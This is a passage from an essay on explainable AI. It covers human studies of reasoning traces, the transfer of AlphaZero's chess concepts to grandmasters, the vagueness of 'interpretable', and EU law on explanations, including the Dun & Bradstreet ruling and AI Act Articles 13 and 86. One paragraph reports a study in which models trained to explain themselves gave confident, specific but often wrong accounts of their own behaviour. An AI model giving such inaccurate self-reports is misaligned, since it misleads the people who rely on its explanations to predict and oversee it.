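Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in it affect later ones. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for school mathematics problems. To find the dependencies, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the removed sentence.

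Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 four-option questions about the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They averaged 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. Average scores were 38 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent for Qwen3. The most popular answer was right only 40 per cent of the time. How well people expected to do was unrelated to how well they did, and neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question helped.

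This is strong evidence that people cannot see these dependencies by reading, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solves the problem. In one question, the model was about to state the length of a sprint, and that choice depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have begun by considering what to find first. Either continuation could lead to the same solution by the same method, so a reader who missed the link would be wrong about how the text was produced but might still understand the arithmetic.

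### AI models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow, so researchers often ask AI models to make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth tested both people and AI judges. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average for a weaker AI judge and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 for people. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the AI judges could decline to guess. An AI judge and the human participants gave the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, when random yes-or-no answers would agree 50 per cent of the time. An explanation that helps an AI judge may therefore help a person very little.

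The difficulty remains with newer models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers asked models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Five other models, the strongest of them Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted what the first model would do if the input changed. They predicted no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation can therefore leave a reader worse off than having none, as Rudin feared would happen with explanations of black boxes.

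### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The experiments so far mostly test what people can say about a model. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to do something new. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself chess and plays better than any human.

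The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They compared the network's internal activity along a line of play it rated higher with its activity along one it rated lower, and searched for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger in the higher-rated line. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, and if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between humans. They then collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

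Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and planned continuations for the same positions, and finally tried about four new positions per concept. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

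| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls it statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. Given these counts and a total gain of 11 positions, an ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.3. The average gain might still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

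Schut and colleagues call the study only a "proof of concept". They mention that some positions may have been harder than others and the training may have prompted the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut adds in a doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), that nobody tested the grandmasters on a concept they had not studied. Such a test would have shown whether they had learned particular concepts or just how to guess which moves a chess engine would choose. The researchers made a similar comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

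The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and Schut suspects they returned to familiar strategies. But a correct answer could come from a player who only partly understood the concept. One player found AlphaZero's pawn move in the first round but missed the queen move that was part of the plan, then failed to find AlphaZero's move in a new position for the same concept.

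In a more successful case, a player went from solving none of four positions to solving two of four. In one of the first positions, the player had moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares past it, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn advance left the opponent's king exposed enough to justify giving up a queen later. After seeing this, the player could explain why the detour was clever.

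If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they came to understand something without an explanation in words, as Páez thinks people can when they watch an orrery. It is less clear that they understood AlphaZero. They got better at predicting its moves but learned nothing about which parts of the network produced those moves. A mechanistic researcher would say they had learned chess from the model, as a pupil can learn from a teacher without knowing how the teacher's brain works.

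### What the measures disagree about

User studies often reach inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance, according to a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues that *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites. Many of these results are compatible because the tests require different knowledge. A broker only has to know about the loan network to predict its decisions, but she also has to know who repays loans to spot its mistakes. A grandmaster who learns from AlphaZero needs knowledge of chess, rather than of AlphaZero, to play better. Someone can therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another even if none of the tests is faulty.

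The conflict between ratings and the other four measures is more serious, because people who rate themselves highly usually expect to do well. In the studies by Hase and Bansal, Hong and Roth, and Levy and colleagues, and in *Beyond Satisfaction*, how people felt poorly predicted what they could do. The safest conclusion for now is that explanations raise confidence more reliably than ability, and raise ability mainly when they contain something the reader can apply to the next case. Most of the studies are small, and few test ordinary people with the newest models, so the size of the gap could change.

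### An experiment that would separate the two

Existing studies cannot show whether people who fail a test lack information about the model or lack the ability to use it, since better explanations usually contain different information. To distinguish these causes, an experiment would have to keep the information the same and vary only people's ability to use it.

Researchers could use a network like the bank's, with a few more inputs and units so that nobody sees the rule immediately. They could assign people at random to four groups. The first group would receive a true and complete explanation. The second would receive the same explanation after practising on other networks, learning to predict what a change to an input or a unit would do. The third would see many of the network's decisions but no explanation, as the broker does. The fourth would receive a text of the same length that explains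 nothing.

The first two groups would keep the explanation in front of them and answer simple questions about its wording, to confirm they had read it. Everyone would then predict decisions for new applicants, say what particular applicants should change, and predict what would happen if an engineer deleted a unit or the bank raised its approval mark. They would also look for decisions that a computer fault had altered, and rate their own understanding before and after the tests.

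If the first group did as well as the second, having the explanation would be enough for these abilities. If the second group did much better, the first group would have an explanation but lack the understanding that these tests measure. The second group had practised only on other networks, so Khalifa, who holds that understanding is knowing a correct explanation, could not easily answer that they knew more about this one. He could still say that the practice had taught them an ordinary reasoning skill, and that the first group understood the network but were bad at using what they knew.

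The third group would test Páez's claims. If they matched the second group on new applicants but couldn't predict the effects of the engineer's changes to the network, they would have only the functional understanding that Páez considers too shallow. If they could also predict those effects, they would have worked out how the network operates without anyone explaining it.

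## What the vagueness of "interpretable" does to verdicts of success

Experiments can show what applicants, clerks and engineers are able to do with an explanation, but not which of those abilities it must provide to count as a success, because that depends on what we mean by "interpretable". The word is vague and has open texture, so people can agree on every result and still reach opposite verdicts on whether an explanation succeeded.

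### One sentence, four tests

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant with a surplus of 7: "We refused your application because your income exceeded your debt by less than 10." To judge the sentence, we need a sharpening, a precise meaning that someone stipulates for a vague word. Here are four sharpenings of "successful explanation":

| The explanation succeeds if it… | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
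| matches every decision | Pass | The bank refuses exactly the applicants whose surplus is below 10 |
| tells the applicant what to change | Pass | She needs 3 more income or 3 less debt |
| predicts every score | Fail | Surpluses of 15 and 70 both score 10, because the score stops there |
| describes the internal steps | Fail | It mentions neither unit |

If the applicant calls the letter a good explanation and an engineer calls it a bad one, they may both accept everything in this table.

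Some verdicts still hold whichever meaning we choose. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. A letter that attributed the decision to the applicant's postcode, which is not an input, would fail all four tests, so it is a failure. The bank's real letter passes two and fails two, so on Fine's proposal "the letter succeeds" is neither true nor false until somebody picks a meaning. But the real letter does better than the postcode letter on two tests and no worse on the other two, so we can call it the better explanation without picking a meaning.

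A more precise definition of "interpretable" can still be vague. The letter passes the second test only if the applicant knows which figures the bank used. If the bank recorded her debt as 35 when she owes 32, she should have got the loan, but the letter would not reveal the mistake. Anyone applying the test still has to decide whether "tells the applicant what to change" includes letting her spot a wrong figure.

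### An approval in which nothing seems to matter

An applicant who earns 50 and owes 35 has a surplus of 15, so changing her income or debt by 1 leaves her score at 10. A method such as LIME that measures local sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, would therefore give both inputs a zero. By that measure, neither mattered.

A loan officer might find this absurd, since the bank approved the applicant because she earns so much more than she owes. To find out whether the officer and the method's designer really disagree, we can stop using the disputed word and see what is left to argue about, a test the philosopher David Chalmers recommended in 2011. Without the word "mattered", the designer says that a change of 1 would have left the score at 10, and the officer says that the bank would have refused the applicant if she had owed 41. Both statements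 are true, so the designer and the officer disagreed only about what "mattered" means.

They would disagree about the model if the designer also predicted that she could safely borrow another 10. That loan would cut her surplus to 5, and the bank would refuse her. An engineer can run the network to show who is right.

Some disputes remain even when both people know all the facts and know that they are using the word differently. The officer and the designer might still argue about which meaning the bank should adopt for its letters. More experiments on the network would not end that argument. It is about more than words, because the outcome affects what information applicants receive.

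This matters more to people the bank refuses. Suppose the method measures changes in the decision instead of the score. Our refused applicant has a surplus of 7, and the bank would also have refused her at 6 or 8, so by this method neither her income nor her debt mattered. When income or debt changes by 1, only applicants with a surplus of 9 or 10 would get a different result. A bank that defined an explanation as a list of these sensitivities could therefore give nearly everyone a correct explanation consisting of two zeros.

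### How official bodies define the words

Official bodies have to make such choices for their readers, and they have made different ones. In the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns what the system's output means given the purpose it was designed for. Roughly, explainability is about how the system reached a decision, and interpretability is about why. By these definitions, the bank's letter helps with interpretability, but only the account of both units provides explainability. Gambhir and colleagues use the two words almost the other way round.

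In 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published an AI vocabulary that defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. The bank's letter names the two important factors in plain words, so it seems to meet this definition, although it did not meet NIST's. Read strictly, though, the definition requires the system itself to express the factors, and here the loan network produced only a number and a clerk wrote the letter.

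In 2025 ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It describes methods for meeting the objectives of different groups, including policymakers and users, over a system's lifetime. This is similar to Zednik's list of roles. A company that says its model is explainable in line with the specification has therefore told us little until it names the group and the objective.

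In Britain, the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute divided explanations by subject into six types, which Mittelstadt lists in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data it used, and the steps taken on fairness, on safety and performance, and on the system's effects on society. The bank's letter gives only a rationale, so a customer who suspects discrimination could reasonably say she got no explanation, if she means the fairness type.

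"Transparency" has the same problem. Unlike Lipton, Mittelstadt uses it for how a system is designed, tested and governed, and uses "interpretability" for questions about the model itself. A bank could therefore be transparent in Mittelstadt's sense by publishing full records of its testing, even if it kept the formula secret.

None of these definitions includes a threshold. "In a way people can understand" does not specify which people must understand, or how many. An auditor could use the definitions to sort explanations into types, but would need something more to judge an explanation inadequate.

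### What the Court of Justice decided about "meaningful information"

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Judges have to decide whether particular explanations meet this standard, but the law does not define "meaningful".

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a mobile operator's refusal to give a woman, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that this explanation did not let her understand her score.

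The firm's answer shows how little a true statement can convey. Our bank could truthfully write that its network gives income and debt equal weight, since the weights are 1 and −1, and the applicant would still not know why it refused her or what to do next. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good. That account fails even the first of the four tests, because it does not match the decision.

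CK had won, but nobody had settled what the firm now had to send her. The city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the judgment, reasoning that the firm had already done its duty, and she went back to court. That court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that the firm had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received on each factor
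- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the account was accurate. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" requires.

The judges began by comparing translations of the law. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish words put more emphasis on the information's importance. The German and English words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary instead of choosing one.

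The Court then reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to challenge automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. It concluded that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Firms must provide this explanation even if their systems are complicated.

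Erasmus and colleagues would still call a full derivation an explanation, but it no longer satisfies the bank's duty to the applicant under EU law. The bank's letter probably would, because the Court of Justice suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far changing the person's data would have changed the result. That is nearly the same as the second test in the table.

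Borderline cases remain. The loan network's formula has three lines, and a judge might not think it "complex". It is also unclear what "actually applied" requires. The letter leaves out both units, so someone who insists on mechanistic faithfulness could deny that it describes the procedure actually applied. The Court's suggestion about changed data counts against this reading, since a firm can work out the effects of changes from the outputs alone. The choice between readings is harmless for the loan network, but it could matter a great deal for a firm that can summarise its network only with an approximation such as LIME.

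The ruling also allows different accounts for different readers. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A judge might therefore study the bank's formula while the applicant receives a one-sentence explanation. Austria had a general rule denying access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not permit this.

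### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If our bank bought the loan network from a software company, the company would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

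| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Date of application for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data owes the person concerned meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer a sufficiently transparent system and clear instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts about existing systems |

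*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and the measures that help people oversee it. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical capabilities that provide information to help explain the system's output.

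The letter that satisfies the applicant would not satisfy this provision. A bank employee who sees a score of 10 may think that the applicant only just qualified, when her surplus could be 15 or 70. If the bank set interest rates by score, it would unknowingly charge applicants with surpluses of 15 and 70 the same rate. The bank has to know that scores stop at 10 to interpret the output, so the third test in the table counts for Article 13, and the letter failed that test.

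The Act uses different terms in different places. Article 13 refers to interpreting outputs, and Article 86 refers to explanations. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's introductory recitals, says deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". Courts use recitals as a guide to a law's purpose, but recitals are not binding by themselves. An employee could interpret every score correctly, including the ceiling, without knowing that the network has two units. She would meet Article 13's standard, but whether she met the recital's would depend on how much of the system's workings she was expected to understand.

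*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, is written for people like our applicant. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a system in the third annex, with some exceptions, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank's letter gives the main element, but the bank would also have to tell her that a network scored her and whether anyone reviewed the result.

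The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. If the network alone refuses her, she has to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a manager reads the score and then decides. An analysis published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force a week before that date, postponed the section containing Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the third annex and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the EU's product-safety laws. The stated reasons include delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up national authorities. As the law firm Steptoe points out, the regulation does not change the dates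 of obligations it does not specifically address. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it already applies in December 2026.

The scope of Article 86 is less certain. The EU postponed several rules, including those for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system has that status yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption would apply to everything in the Act except its outright prohibitions, including Article 86. On that reading, a bank whose network was already in use in 2026 might owe no explanation under the Act for years, though it would still owe one under the GDPR for fully automated refusals.

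Standards organisations will have to define much of what is still vague, since a provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the requirements they cover. How these organisations work has therefore become a political question. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the organisations write the standards.

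### The case for fixing a definition

CK's case is an argument for precision. She won a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the firm had to tell her about a €10 phone contract. Few people would persist that long. A list of required contents, even an imperfect one, would have let the Vienna authorities check the firm's answer quickly.

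Companies also benefit from knowing what the law requires before a regulator fines them, and regulators in 27 countries are more likely to treat companies alike if they share a definition. The regulation that postponed Article 13 warns that rules without timely standards and guidance risk "divergent interpretation and uneven application".

Consumer groups worry more about the people affected by the decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, calls for authoritative guidelines on Article 86 and warns that without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants companies to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. It also wants consumers to be able to use an explanation as the basis of a complaint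 to a regulator if it suggests that the company has broken the law.

BEUC's proposal amounts to a demanding fifth sharpening, under which an explanation would succeed only if it let the consumer spot a possible breach, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. The bank's letter fails this test because the applicant can learn from it how to get a loan next time, but not whether the bank ever checked the rule for bias. Adding that information would make the letter longer, and the GDPR calls for concise explanations, so guidelines would have to specify which purpose comes first.

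### The case against

Once officials settle on a definition, companies can meet it without helping anyone. The two zeros would satisfy a rule requiring a list of local sensitivities, and Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting would satisfy one requiring firms to disclose how they weight their data. Vaguer law worked rather well against that statement, because the Austrian court could ask whether CK understood her score and see that she didn't.

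A definition can also fail on systems its writers did not have in mind, as the expert's list in CK's case shows. The list fits only scores made of separate factors, each divided into intervals with fixed values, such as 12 points for an age from 30 to 39. Many traditional credit scores work this way. The loan network doesn't, because every extra unit of income counts until the score reaches its ceiling, and the value of an extra unit depends on the debt. A language model that read an applicant's bank statements would have no fixed list of factors. The firm could answer "not applicable" to half the list, or hand over billions of weights as "the formula", and either answer would be accurate.

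The Court's approach works better in such cases. Its test is whether the person can understand and challenge the decision, and judges can apply it to any system, including those not yet built. Krishnan's advice to name the purpose instead of demanding interpretability leads to a similar approach. The drawback is that companies and applicants may not know what the test requires until a judge rules.

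BEUC fears that companies will comply only formally if the right stays vague, while opponents of a fixed definition fear the same if the right becomes too precise. They can't both be right about the same companies and the same rules, so this part of the dispute is about facts.

A compromise would be to test what an explanation achieves rather than list what it must contain. For example, a regulator could require that 8 out of 10 refused applicants who read a bank's letter can say what change would have led to approval. That test is precise, it applies to any system, and a row of zeros would fail it. But it serves only one purpose, so a bank could pass while hiding discrimination, and 8 out of 10 is as arbitrary as any other cutoff for a vague word.

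### What evidence would decide between them

Researchers could begin by testing how vague the present standard is in practice. They could collect a few hundred real explanation letters and ask officials from several countries to judge independently whether each one is "clear and meaningful". If the officials agreed on nearly all ordinary letters and disagreed only on unusual ones, there would be little need for a definition. If they disagreed on ordinary letters, companies and applicants could not tell whether a letter met the standard, and the case for a precise definition would be strong.

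Agreement is not enough, though, since officials could agree to accept useless letters. In a second study, researchers could ask volunteers to apply for imaginary loans and put deliberate mistakes in some of the decisions, such as a debt that the bank recorded twice or a rule that penalised one district. Some companies would write their refusal letters under a fixed list of contents, others under a general duty to let people challenge the decision, and others under a test of results. Researchers would count how many volunteers found the mistakes and how many could say what to change, and would have officials judge the letters. If officials approved many of the letters written under a rule but volunteers found few of the mistakes, that rule would be producing formal compliance, whichever side had proposed it.

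The companies would need a real incentive to do the minimum, perhaps a payment for letters that passed and were cheap to produce, because people who are trying to help are unlikely to settle for formal compliance.

To test the worry about new systems, the researchers would write all the rules for traditional credit scores, then apply them unchanged to a network and to a language model that reads bank statements. If the fixed list did best on traditional scores but very badly on the language model, legislators would have a reason to use lists for familiar systems and keep a general duty for the rest. If it did well on both, the worry about new systems would be much weaker, at least for lending.

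The EU may supply some weaker evidence by itself. Article 86 already applies on paper, so if the Commission issues the guidelines that BEUC wants, researchers could compare letters from before and after. The exemption for existing systems may leave few letters to compare. Companies might also improve their letters because of court rulings or bad publicity, so a change after the guidelines would not show that the guidelines caused it.
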